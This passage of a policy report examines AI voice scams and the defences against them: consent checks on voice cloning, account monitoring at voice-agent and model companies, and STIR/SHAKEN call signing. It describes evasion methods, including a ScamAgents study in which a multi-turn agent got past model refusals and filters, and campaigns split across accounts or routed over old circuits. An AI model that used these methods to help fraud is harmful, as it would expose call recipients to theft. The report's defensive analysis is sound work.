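If so, ElevenLabs applies its strict check to the product phone scammers need least. A professional clone requires at least 30 minutes of clean audio, far more than most people's social media clips would supply. An instant clone requires about a minute and gives what Limebear calls "a convincing likeness". A phone line also carries a narrower range of sound than a studio recording, which hides some of the difference between the two types of clone.

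Speechify used to accept a speaker's name and email address as proof of consent from companies that clone voices through its programming interface (API). It stopped accepting this on 23 September 2026, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. It gave customers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it regarded unchecked cloning as "a safety liability".

A customer's software now requests a single-use phrase from Speechify, and the phrase expires quickly. The speaker reads it aloud, and Speechify transcribes the recording to check the words and compares the voice with the sample. If either doesn't match, Speechify refuses to make the clone. The speaker doesn't have to be the customer, so a publisher can clone an author who reads the phrase but can't vouch for the author instead. Clones made under the old rule still work.

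The notice applies to the API and doesn't mention Speechify Studio, the company's voiceover tool. Eight weeks before the change, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published its complaint about Speechify. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had prepared the complaint for the FTC and state attorneys general. The testers opened accounts with only an email address. Studio prompted them to read a script but accepted a recording of different words. It also prompted them to tick a box and type a name but verified neither.

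The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to read the message from the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify Studio had required them to tick a box declaring that the voice did not belong to a celebrity or politician. The complaint is an advocacy document, but it describes the tests in enough detail for Speechify or a regulator to repeat them.

Google is more restrictive. Its customers must request access before they can clone a voice, according to Google Cloud's *Voice cloning*. This lets Google review customers before they upload any recording, but it also delays honest users.

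### Scams that need no cloned voice

A victim who has never spoken to the bank's fraud department doesn't know what its staff sound like, so any realistic voice will do. The Consumer Federation's testers had both ready-made and cloned Speechify voices read scripts from known scams. Speechify didn't block a script in which a caller posing as a postal worker asked for card details to pay an unpaid fee of $1.45, or one in which a caller posing as a tax official threatened criminal charges. The testers also used a script in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 bail. Cloning the grandchild's voice makes that call more convincing, but scammers made such calls before they could clone voices.

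Consent checks would therefore not stop any of the 50,000 daily calls in the hypothetical bank campaign. Cloning is also poorly suited to mass calling. To call 50,000 families in a relative's voice, a scammer would need 50,000 clones, each with a usable recording and the right grandparent's phone number. Software could do some of that searching, so this may become easier. For now, cloning without consent is mostly a problem in smaller, targeted scams, which can still take thousands of dollars from each victim.

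A scammer posing as a tax inspector doesn't need to copy a particular person's voice. The FBI received reports of almost $798 million in losses to government impersonation scams in 2025, about double the 2023 figure, according to the Consumer Federation. That total includes scams that didn't use the phone, and it doesn't show how many used AI.

### Models that anyone can download

Some cloning models are free to download and run on a private computer, where no company sees the sample or asks for consent. Hugging Face, which hosts many such models, proposed a partial solution, the "voice consent gate," in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). A language model writes a new sentence in which the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model, and the speaker reads it into a microphone. If speech recognition finds that the spoken words match the sentence, the program passes the recording to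 the cloning model.

Hugging Face published the consent gate as sample code for developers to add to their own programs. It helps a developer who wants to ask for consent, but a scammer who downloads a cloning model can leave it out.

Downloadable models also weaken the checks at commercial services. Hugging Face warns that someone could use another speech system to generate the consent phrase in the speaker's voice. ElevenLabs' ten-second limit makes this harder, but Brookman described software that already changes one person's voice into another's in real time. A voice match offers little protection against a good clone, which is meant to sound like the person in the sample.

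According to Claburn, Gedye acknowledged that open-source cloning software complicates matters but argued that it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. Her argument holds for scammers who lack the skill or equipment to run a model themselves. Commercial services are easier to use, and some connect directly to software that makes phone calls, so a real consent check would slow those scammers down. Being refused would matter much less to a scammer who can already make a clone good enough to pass the check.

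## Monitoring of accounts by speech, voice-agent and model companies

A scammer who has passed the identity check and needs no cloned voice can start calling. The companies that supply the agent, the voice or the language model can then detect the fraud only from how the scammer uses the account.

Some companies monitor accounts much more closely than others. ElevenLabs monitors activity on its platform with AI classifiers, supported by human reviewers and internal investigations, and takes reports from the public and outside organisations. It bans persistent or serious violators and refers illegal activity to the police. It says its safeguards sometimes block honest customers by mistake, but it gives no figures for any of this. Phonely, which sells AI phone agents, states in its *Acceptable Use Policy* that it "does not monitor or vet the content of calls, messages, or campaigns" for compliance,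 though it may suspend a customer if it discovers a violation.

### From evidence to action

A voice-agent platform can monitor accounts using the agent's instructions, the call list, transcripts, call records, and payment and login details. Reading customers' conversations intrudes on privacy.

A company can score text with a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a passage is to belong to a category such as bank impersonation. Simple rules work for call traffic. Talkdesk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, prohibits customers of its call-centre software from making many unanswered calls from one number in a month or having a low average call length.

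Twilio publishes thresholds in *Voice Insights Trust & Engagement Insights*, its guide to a dashboard where customers monitor their own calls. Twilio doesn't say that it suspends accounts at these thresholds, but it presents the dashboard as a way to avoid suspension.

| Measure | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered by a person or voicemail | Above 75% | Below 40% |
| Answered calls shorter than six seconds | Below 7% | Above 15% |
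| Calls blocked by AT&T, T-Mobile or Verizon | Below 3% | Above 5% |
| Calls to numbers that don't exist | Below 0.5% | Above 1% |

Dead numbers are a warning sign because a caller who dials random or sequential numbers hits many of them. Elsewhere in the same guide, Twilio treats even a 0.5% rate as high-risk. A business with an old customer list could reach that rate too.

The threshold a company sets for flagging accounts determines how many honest customers it stops. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 10,000 active accounts, 20 of them run by scammers, and its classifier catches 95% of scam accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It would flag 19 scammers and about 100 honest customers, so about five in six flags would be false positives. Any detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will have this problem when only one account in 500 is fraudulent, which is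 a good reason to have a person review flagged accounts before banning them.

Companies can also respond to abuse in steps. Twilio's *Fraud & Abuse Response Guide* describes restricting an account, taking back its phone numbers, suspending a campaign and suspending the account. Twilio may also suspend an account temporarily after a large spike in traffic. A company can reasonably impose a temporary suspension on weaker evidence than a ban would require, because a suspension is easier to undo.

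The mildest measure is a rate limit, which applies before anyone suspects a customer of fraud. *Concurrency*, from the voice-agent platform Synthflow, describes limits on how many calls a customer can have active at once and how many it can start per second, with two per second as an example. At that rate, a scammer could dial 50,000 people in seven hours. Synthflow sets these limits to protect stability and call quality, and they would do little against fraud. Retell AI also limits calls per second and offers to adjust most limits case by case. A request for a higher limit would be a good time for a platform to ask what the calls are for.

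### Messages, conversations and accounts

The simplest safeguards are models that refuse harmful requests and filters that score each message as it arrives. In *ScamAgents*, Badhe (2025) used language models to build an agent that produced scam-call scripts over many turns of conversation. The models' refusals and content filters, including strong safeguards on individual prompts, were ineffective against it. Badhe concluded that companies need to audit whole conversations and control the agent as a unit. The people on the other end were simulated, so the study provides evidence about the safeguards but little about how real victims would respond.

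Single messages are poor evidence of a bank scam. A real bank's agent might say that it is calling about an unusual payment, ask for the customer's name and mention that a security code is on its way, so none of these lines is suspicious on its own. If the agent then asks the customer to read the code aloud, the conversation looks like an account takeover. Even the full transcript may leave some doubt, since real fraud departments have similar conversations. A mismatch between the bank named in the call and the verified name on the voice-service account, as with the landscaping business, can remove that doubt.

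However, a platform that waits for more evidence may act too late. In the test by Fang and colleagues, the agent that moved money out of a bank account needed about three minutes. Scoring the transcript after such a call would protect later victims but not the person on the call. Scoring during the call could help, but the platform would have to decide from less of the conversation.

Checking many conversations from the same account makes even a weak classifier useful. If a classifier recognised only 5% of a scammer's conversations as fraud, and its misses were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of missing 100 in a row. An account holding 2,000 conversations in a ten-hour day would reach 100 in half an hour. In practice the misses would not be independent, because the agent follows the same instructions every time, so a classifier that misses one call may miss them all. Call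 statistics are a useful second source of evidence because they don't depend on the script.

### The invented campaign on one account and on 500

If the invented bank scam used a single account, it would be hard to miss, because all 50,000 daily calls and the bank script would be under one customer's name. The account's answer rate might still look ordinary, because Twilio counts voicemail as an answer. But the share of short calls will rise if people hang up quickly, and 500 dead numbers on the day's list would bring the account to Twilio's 1% threshold.

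A scammer could split the campaign across 500 accounts, so that each has only four conversations and stays within HighLevel's daily limit. The text-message version is "snowshoe sending", which Deutsche Telekom's *What is Considered Fraud?* defines as spreading messages over many source numbers to dilute reputation metrics and evade filters.

Splitting calls among many accounts lowers each account's call count but leaves the percentage that go to dead numbers about the same. Percentages based on few calls are noisy, however. If 3% of a scammer's numbers are dead, against 0.4% of an honest clinic's, Twilio's 1% threshold would separate the two almost perfectly at 10,000 calls a day. At 100 calls a day, chance alone would keep about one scam account in five at or below the threshold on any given day and push about one honest account in 16 above it. A few weeks of calls would separate them again,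 but the scammer may have finished by then.

The platform still carries the same 2,000 conversations each day, and a classifier that recognised 5% of them would still produce about 100 flags. But those flags are now spread across 500 accounts, and on a typical day four accounts in five would have none. To see the pattern, the platform has to work out that the accounts are connected.

A company can look for signs that one customer controls several accounts, such as a shared payment card, login address, device or identity document, and it can compare agents' instructions and call lists. Retell's rule of one verified account per person serves the same purpose. Most single links could have an innocent explanation. For example, a marketing agency that sets up the same appointment agent for 50 dentists will use one office, one card and nearly identical instructions. It is much harder to explain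 50 accounts that share a card and are registered to unrelated small businesses, but whose agents all say they are calling from the same bank.

Linking accounts also makes evasion more expensive. At an illustrative price of $200 each, 500 separate identities would cost a scammer $100,000. But a platform can link only its own accounts. If a scammer opened 50 accounts at each of ten companies, each company would see only a tenth of the campaign.

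### Retell's flags and the people who appeal them

Retell doesn't publish its rules for flagging an agent, but customers describe the results on its public support forum. Anyone can post there, including a scammer pretending to be an aggrieved business, and customers whose calls go through have little reason to write. The posts are useful as examples of what can go wrong for a customer, but not for estimating how often it happens.

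When Retell blocks an agent, the customer's software receives an error message citing a "potential of violation of Retell's Terms of Service" and directing the customer to an email. In the forum thread *API error when using v2/create-phone-call* (Janysh, 2026), the forum's automated assistant said that Retell typically uses that email to ask about the nature of the calls, where the customer got people's details, and how the customer will fix any "unhealthy metrics". If the assistant is right, Retell scores call statistics as well as words. The assistant also warned that agents become harder to unban after each violation.

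One Retell customer reported repeated flags for a suspected "Transfer Scam". According to evan.chu, in *Repeated Flagging of Outbound Call Agent*, the agent handled mail-order authorisations and confirmed prescription refills. Nobody in the thread explains the label, which could mean a call that software opens before passing the victim to a person, or one that asks for a transfer of money. A classifier might wrongly flag a refill call under either meaning, since the call can involve confirming someone's identity, discussing an order and handing them over to staff. The agent's identity check also covered another account with its own agents, which may have added to the suspicion. Retell unblocked the agent quickly, but the customer wanted an assurance that flags would not interrupt a larger roll-out.

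High call volume also seems to trigger flags. In *Account on Hold because of High Volume Calls*, Retell put the user fatima's account on hold and asked for verification. Fatima sent the information but received only automated replies until a staff member eventually forwarded the ticket to the team that lifts bans. In *How to prevent being shutdown by Retell?*, a customer who also blamed call volume wrote that Retell had once blocked a single agent and had now shut down the whole account. Retell's support system asked for contracts, incorporation papers or a website.

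Call volume can't explain every block. In *ToS Violation Flag on New Account*, ro1 reported completing the identity check, making several test calls and losing outbound calling the next morning. In *Unable to make outbound calls*, retellai1 reported a block after "a handful of test calls". Both said they never received the promised email.

The most detailed appeal, *Urgent* (2026), came from a company that runs voice agents for real estate firms. The company listed seven blocked calls between 19 and 24 February and offered its tax registration letter, scripts and sample recordings. It had received no explanation and asked Retell for the specific reason. Staff resolved the case by email. In another thread titled *Urgent* from the same week, a customer said they had been testing the agent on their own cellphone. Almost a day later, a staff member promised that the account "will be unbanned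 soon".

Retell has the same reason to be vague about its flags as about its identity check, but it should still tell customers when a review starts. Customers who don't know about a review can't supply the documents that would end it.

A genuine business can still break the rules on automated calls. In the post, the customer ro1 describes cold-calling property owners about selling. ro1 mentions compliance instructions in the agents' prompts, but doesn't say that the owners had agreed to receive calls from an artificial voice, as US law generally requires. Blocking this account may have been correct even if nobody intended fraud.

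In an undated notice, *Twilio Outbound Number Fallback Notification*, Retell AI told customers that it had found "bad actors" on its platform. Its account with Twilio, its phone supplier, could not make outbound calls while Retell investigated its identity checks, so calls from Retell numbers went out under substitute numbers from another phone company, Telnyx. Some customers' misuse had disrupted service for everyone who relied on Retell's Twilio account. This risk gives a platform a strong incentive to block suspicious accounts before investigating them fully.

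Others have criticised Retell for doing too little. Kriplani, writing in November 2025 for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that Retell's guardrails were weak enough to let people with little technical knowledge make phishing calls on a large scale. Retell had not released a statement in response. Kriplani advised developers to require human approval for high-risk or high-volume tasks. The warning is based on one researcher's report and includes no figures for how many such calls Retell would have stopped. This criticism and the forum complaints could both be right, because a crude filter can block pharmacies and still miss scammers.

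### How model hosts find scam networks

Model companies have a harder time identifying scammers, because much of what scammers ask for is ordinary work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), published that October, reports that the company banned networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and that most of their requests were for simple tasks like translation. One scam centre in Myanmar also used the models to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts.

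Scam wording in an account's messages does not reliably show that the user is a scammer. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud, so a filter that banned accounts for containing scam messages would ban many intended victims.

A host can learn about a scam from an account's wider activity, as the February 2026 cases show. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, and one customer that connected its own software to OpenAI's models, over an operation it called Date Bait. The scammers ran social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, and a chatbot posing as a receptionist sent those who responded to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI judged that the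 network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

A reviewer could learn almost nothing from a single affectionate message in Indonesian, but the scammers' administrative use of ChatGPT left little room for doubt. They had it produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments such as the "Reception Team". A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

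OpenAI also banned a group it called False Witness, which offered to recover fraud victims' lost money. The group posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and it charged fees in advance. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from its targets, but also to make fake bar association cards.

In both cases, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed, and it couldn't verify the scammers' claims about victims or income. The cases are an imperfect guide to phone fraud because these networks worked mainly through ads and text messages. A phone campaign run through a voice-agent platform might be harder for the model host to spot, because the host may see none of the office work around the calls.

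Some investigations start with leads from outside account monitoring. One of the scam networks in the October 2025 report had sent a recruitment text to an OpenAI investigator, and a lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI found that large scam centres often try to restart after a ban and change parts of their behaviour to avoid detection, so the company then has to look for new accounts.

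### Anthropic's ban and appeal counts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes more numbers than the voice companies do. It reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Its February and August 2025 updates cover the two half-years before that.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
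| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic overturned about one ban in 850 in the latest period, but only about 4% of banned users appealed, so this is not its error rate. If the rest were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who appealed, Anthropic made about 47,000 mistakes in six months rather than the 1,700 it overturned. The true figure could be lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, or higher, since some wrongly banned users will have gone to a competitor instead of appealing.

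The counts combine every kind of violation, so they don't show how many bans were for scams, let alone phone scams. One person may also hold many of the banned accounts. Some of the doubling in late 2025 may come from counting more kinds of bans. Anthropic's 2026 update lists breaches of its commercial and consumer terms and its regional restrictions among the grounds for enforcement, while in August 2025 the company named only its usage policy.

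The published figures are less useful for judging a defence against fraud than three that are missing: how long scam accounts operated before the company stopped them, how many conversations they held in that time, and how many of the accounts the company learned about only from a victim or the police. A company could ban a million accounts and still protect few people if each account had run for a month first.

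### The Hassan letters

On 16 April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, which all offer voice cloning, to ask for some of these figures. In December 2025, the Joint Economic Committee (2025) published letters about scams that Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley had sent to AI model companies, including Anthropic.

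In the letter to ElevenLabs published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Hassan asked whether the company detects phrases common in scams, how often it tests whether its prohibitions work, and whether it catches users who pose as bank or government officials. She asked how many users it had banned for scams, how it keeps them from returning and when it reports them to the police. She also asked how many voice-cloning violations it had detected before generating the voice, how many it had detected only afterwards, and how often its block on public figures' voices succeeds.

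The before-and-after question is the best of these because the answer would show whether the checks prevent misuse or mostly help to deal with it afterward. Hassan didn't ask how many bans the company had later reversed, so even complete answers would give little information about the effect on honest customers.

According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, an ElevenLabs spokesperson cited "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including automated and human reviews and blocks on cloning public figures, but gave no numbers. LOVO, Speechify and VEED didn't immediately respond to Axios. None of the four companies appears to have published its answers to Hassan by early December 2026.

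## Call authentication with STIR/SHAKEN

Phone companies can see the caller ID number, but they don't normally listen to calls, so they can't search for a bank script the way a voice-agent platform can. A scammer posing as a bank gains a lot by showing the bank's real number, and this spoofing was easy for years because each network passed along whatever number it received.

STIR/SHAKEN lets the provider that originates a call digitally sign the caller's number, so the provider that delivers the call can tell who signed it and whether anyone changed it on the way. STIR is a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and SHAKEN is the telephone industry's specification for using that group's protocols. In the TRACED Act, Congress told the FCC to require the system on internet-based phone networks. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026),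 notice of proposed rules FCC 26-32, describes how the system works and where it fails.

### How a provider signs a call

A call on an internet-based network starts with a setup message, the SIP INVITE, which carries the caller's number and the number called.

1. The originating provider receives the setup message and works out which customer sent it and whether that customer has the right to the number shown.
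2. Its software writes the main facts about the call into a short token called a PASSporT.
3. The software signs the token with a private key, a secret number that only the provider should hold.
4. It puts the token into a part of the setup message called the Identity header, along with the web address of the provider's certificate, and sends the call on.
5. Intermediate providers pass the header along. They may remove it only if they must do so to complete the call or if it threatens their network's security.
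6. The terminating provider fetches the certificate, which contains the public key that matches the private one, and checks the signature.

The body of a token, with invented numbers, looks like this:

```
{
  "attest": "A",
  "dest": {"tn": ["13125550187"]},
  "iat": 1796137200,
  "orig": {"tn": "12025550142"},
  "origid": "7f3c1a52-0b6e-4d1f-9a83-2c5e8f017b44"
}
```

The "orig" field holds the caller's number and "dest" the number called. The "iat" field is the time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, here 3 p.m. UTC on 1 December 2026. The "attest" field is the attestation level, the provider's statement of how well it knows the caller. The "origid" field is a code the provider assigns to the source of the call, such as one customer or one piece of equipment. Outsiders can't interpret the code, but they can notice when it recurs. A header before the body names the signing method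 and repeats the certificate's address.

The provider signs the token but doesn't encrypt it, so any company that handles the setup message can read it. The signature is a value that only the holder of the private key could have computed from that exact text, and anyone with the public key can check it. The FCC misleadingly writes of "encrypting" the information and of a public key that later companies use to "decrypt" it.

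The terminating provider also compares the numbers in the token with those in the setup message, which won't match if a company along the way has changed the caller ID. It checks the time as well, so a scammer can't copy the token from a genuine bank call and attach it to thousands of other calls. Because the token includes the time and the called number, a copy works only for a call to the same number moments later.

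A small provider can pay another company to do the signing. It must still choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate.

### The three attestation levels

The FCC takes its definitions from the industry standard.

| Level | What the signing provider asserts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | A clinic calls from a number that its own phone company assigned to it |
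| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number | A call centre shows its client's number, which a different phone company assigned |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the tests for A or B | A US company receives the call from a foreign network |

A provider that gives a call an A-level attestation vouches that the caller has not spoofed the number, but a lower level doesn't mean that the number is spoofed. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C, and that carriers might therefore block them or mark them as spam.

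"Customer" in these definitions means the signing provider's direct customer, which may be a reseller rather than the person placing the call.

### Who may sign

A signature is trustworthy only if the certificate behind it is, so the industry set up several bodies to control who gets certificates. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) makes the rules. Its board has 12 members, drawn from phone, cable and internet-calling companies and their trade groups. It picks a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, to apply the rules. A phone company that qualifies receives a Service Provider Code token from iconectiv and presents it to a Certification Authority, which issues the certificate. There were 11 approved Certification Authorities in April 2026.

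Certificates expire, and a provider needs a valid token to get a new one. According to the STI-GA's *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026), a certificate may last up to three years, though most Certification Authorities limit them to one year and some typically issue them for seven days. The Certification Authorities never see the calls and do not help decide the attestation levels.

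A provider qualifies for a token if it has filed the FCC's annual revenue form (Form 499-A), holds an industry company code and appears in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies file their anti-robocall plans. These requirements don't show whether the company is honest or even has an office. The STI-GA says it should be able to rely on the database because the FCC ought to vet the entries, but the FCC accepts every filing and removes bad ones later. Forty-nine State Attorneys General (2026) reported that, in their lawsuit against the phone company Avid Telecom, they sent subpoenas to its upstream providers at the addresses in the database. Many came back as undeliverable, and some reached people who had never heard of the provider. A representative of the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls, testified that the FCC revenue form is "not that hard to get".

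Providers rarely lose their tokens. The FCC wrote that the Governance Authority (STI-GA) had never permanently revoked one on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. The STI-GA disputes this, counting eight investigations that began with complaints from state attorneys general. One ended in a permanent revocation, and another in a suspension that became permanent after the FCC acted against the provider. The other six providers corrected their signing. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 1,494 originating providers were signing calls, so even the STI-GA's count amounts to very little enforcement.

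### Honest signatures on dishonest calls

A provider that signs a call at level A vouches for the number but not for what the caller will say. In the invented bank campaign, the scammer rents 500 phone numbers. If the company that assigned the numbers also puts the calls onto the network and has checked the scammer's identity documents, A is the correct level for all 50,000 calls, and the terminating provider will find a valid signature on each one.

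A provider that follows the rules wouldn't give an A-level attestation to a scammer who displays a bank's own number, so a scammer who wants one has to call from an unfamiliar number and explain why it's different. That should help people who compare the number with the one on their card, but it won't help a victim who knows that banks call from many numbers.

A scammer could get an A attestation even more easily by using a voice-agent platform. If the platform buys phone service in bulk, it is the originating provider's customer, and the provider can identify it and may also have assigned it the numbers. The provider could then justify signing the scammer's calls with an A, even though it has never heard of the scammer. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap" and thinks fraudsters exploit it to hide from the originating provider.

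In October 2025 the FCC proposed that a carrier that tells a customer's phone a call has an A-level signature, the highest attestation, should also have to send the caller's verified name. The National Consumer Law Center and two other groups objected to the premise that such calls are unlikely to be spoofed. They argued that even A-level calls are not always safe, because callers can "rent" numbers for temporary use (NCLC, 2026).

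Callers can also get around the system with a SIM box, a device that holds many mobile SIM cards and makes calls arriving over the internet look like ordinary mobile calls. To the mobile carrier, each call appears to come from its own subscriber, using that subscriber's own number. The call-analytics company Transaction Network Services (TNS) cites SIM boxes as one reason an A now gives less assurance that a call is legitimate.

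The signature is still useful after the call because it identifies the provider that put the call onto the network. The STI-GA describes the system's purpose as helping investigators find the source of illegal calls faster. On that view, an A-level signature on a scam call is not a failure as long as someone follows it up.

### Signatures at the wrong level

Some providers give A-level attestations to callers who don't qualify for them. The best-known case is Lingo Telecom, which gave them to 3,978 spoofed robocalls in the cloned voice of President Biden. Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers it was entitled to. The standard contributes to this problem by leaving each provider to decide what counts as a "legitimate right" to a number, on the assumption that a careless provider will damage its own reputation.

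The FCC collected several measurements of how common the problem is, all from parties with an interest in the outcome. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half carried an A or a B. An A is supposed to rule out such spoofing. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, reported that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. That figure is harder to interpret, because an A is correct for an illegal call from a properly assigned number.

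TNS has a cleaner test, which looks at calls from invalid numbers. These numbers can't belong to any caller, so an A-level attestation on such a call is always wrong. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, publishes monthly figures from its customers' traffic, including the attestation levels used by the ten authorised signers with the highest percentage of robocalls among their signed calls. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports that those ten gave A-level attestation to 98.6% of their calls. A month later the share was 71%. The swing was larger the year before. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) reports B-level attestation for 71.8% of the top ten's calls and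 A-level for only 27.2%, and by December the A-level share was back at 88.1%. Part of this variation must be turnover, since the ten are not necessarily the same companies each month, but it would still be unwise to build a filter around any one level.

ZipDX, a telecommunications company that often files comments with the FCC, argues that some providers sign calls with a lower attestation level than they should so that their calls attract less scrutiny.

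### Calls that arrive without a signature

Many calls still lose their signature on the way. The signature travels in the Identity header, which works on internet-based networks but which older telephone equipment, known as TDM, can't carry. A call that starts and ends on internet-based networks therefore arrives unsigned if one company along the way uses TDM to pass it on. A later company may sign the call again, but only at level C, because it doesn't know the caller.

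TransNexus found that 49% of the calls its customers received in October 2024 were signed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reported that the share had fallen to 38%, which the company blamed partly on routing over old circuits. The share then rose to 44.4% in December 2025, 54.3% in July 2026 and 54.8% in August, the highest the company had recorded (TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026)). Some of this increase may come from a change in the sample, which TransNexus described as "well over a hundred" phone companies in late 2025 and as "hundreds" in the summer of 2026.

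Signing is much more common in traffic between the largest carriers. TNS (2025) reported that 86% of this traffic was signed in 2024, and that 95% of the signed traffic had A-level attestation. Among smaller carriers, the signed share fell by nearly 25% over the same year. TNS said that robocallers were taking advantage of those companies' reliance on TDM circuits. In its next annual report, TNS named weak signing by smaller carriers as one reason for falling trust in A-level calls.

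Phone companies often send each call over the cheapest route, whether or not it uses older TDM circuits. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade group, and others told the FCC that scammers also choose TDM routes deliberately, to strip the signature and make carriers less likely to block the call. In a separate 2025 proposal, the FCC would require some form of authentication on the old networks as well. According to the National Law Review, the Competitive Carriers Association and CTIA, which represent wireless companies, warned that a mandate could divert resources from replacing those networks.

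### What the levels reveal about a call

TransNexus' figures for August 2026 show roughly how much a terminating provider learns from the attestation level. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level | Robocalls per 10,000 calls received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

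A C-level call is about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level one, but A-level calls are so much more common that they include nearly as many robocalls. A carrier that let every A-level call through would miss about two in five of the signed robocalls in this table. Blocking every C-level call would be worse, since it would stop about 12 other calls for each robocall. The level is useful as one input to a score, and carriers' call-analytics systems use it that way.

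These figures come from TransNexus, a vendor. The three attestation levels add up to 47.5% of calls, but TransNexus reports that 54.8% were signed and doesn't explain the difference. Some robocalls are lawful, so the robocall rates don't measure fraud.

Every three years, the FCC must assess how well the technology works and report to Congress. Before the 2025 review, the agency asked whether it should use broader measures, such as the effect on illegally spoofed calls or on all illegal robocalls, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). In the resulting report, as cited in a later FCC notice, the agency credited the system with supporting call tracing and call analytics. It also acknowledged that providers were signing calls at the wrong levels, which could lead analytics systems to block or label calls wrongly. Monthly signing rates can't measure the system's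 effect on illegal calls, because they don't show how many spoofed calls there would have been without it.

### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

The FCC adopted FCC 26-32 on 20 May 2026. It would tighten the attestation levels and reduce the number of unsigned calls. Much of it concerns phone companies' checks on the companies that send them calls, which the section on tracing covers.

The FCC would write the three levels into its rules and specify what each requires of a provider. A provider could claim to know its customer only if it had met the FCC's customer-checking rules. It could treat the customer's right to use a number as verified if it had assigned the number itself, or if the customer had a delegate certificate, which the company that assigned the number issues as proof of that right. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would no longer be enough. With a delegate certificate,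 the call centre in the table above could earn an A for its client's number.

The proposal would bar providers from knowingly giving calls too high or too low an attestation, and from selling better attestations as an extra. The base penalty would be $1,000 for each call with a wrong attestation. In the invented campaign, an originating provider that wrongly gave an A to its 10,000 daily calls would face $10 million in base penalties for one day's calls. The customer checks would become part of the test for an A, so a provider that skipped them could be penalized even if the scammer's numbers were properly assigned.

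The proposal also covers resold phone service. The company that serves the caller directly would choose the attestation level, and the originating provider would have to sign at that level. This could considerably improve the handling of automated scam calls, because a voice-agent platform knows far more about its customer than the phone company behind it does. But the FCC has not settled which platforms would count as phone companies. It asks about dialling platforms, call centres and cloud services, and quotes a commenter's example of a software firm that lets medical offices schedule reminder calls and probably doesn't consider itself a phone company.

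Under this plan, a careless or dishonest reseller could declare an A, and an originating provider that knows nothing about the caller would have to put it on the call. The FCC raises this problem and asks whether the originating provider should keep the final decision. But then the decision would still rest with a company that doesn't know the caller. The FCC is also considering a possible solution in which the reseller signs under its own certificate, so that a false A would damage the reseller's own record.

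For unsigned calls, the FCC proposes three changes:

- Intermediate and terminating providers would have to block calls that reach them over an internet connection without a signature. Calls to 911, the 988 crisis line and other public safety calls would be exempt, and so would unsigned calls that gateway providers receive from abroad.
- Every intermediate provider that receives a call over an old circuit and passes it on over the internet would have to sign it. At present only the first one in the path must do so.
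- No provider could deliberately send a call over an old circuit when it was able to use a route that keeps the signature.

The blocking rule is the strongest of these, though it could push bad providers onto TDM connections, where it wouldn't apply. The ban on deliberate rerouting is meant to prevent this, but it requires proof of intent, and a provider can always say that the old route was cheaper. The FCC asks whether to drop the intent requirement. It also wants to end an exemption for providers that say they can't obtain a signing token. Its staff found 338 filings that claimed this exemption and judged that none properly explained why it applied, apart from a few from relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, which the FCC is considering separately.

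### Objections and timing

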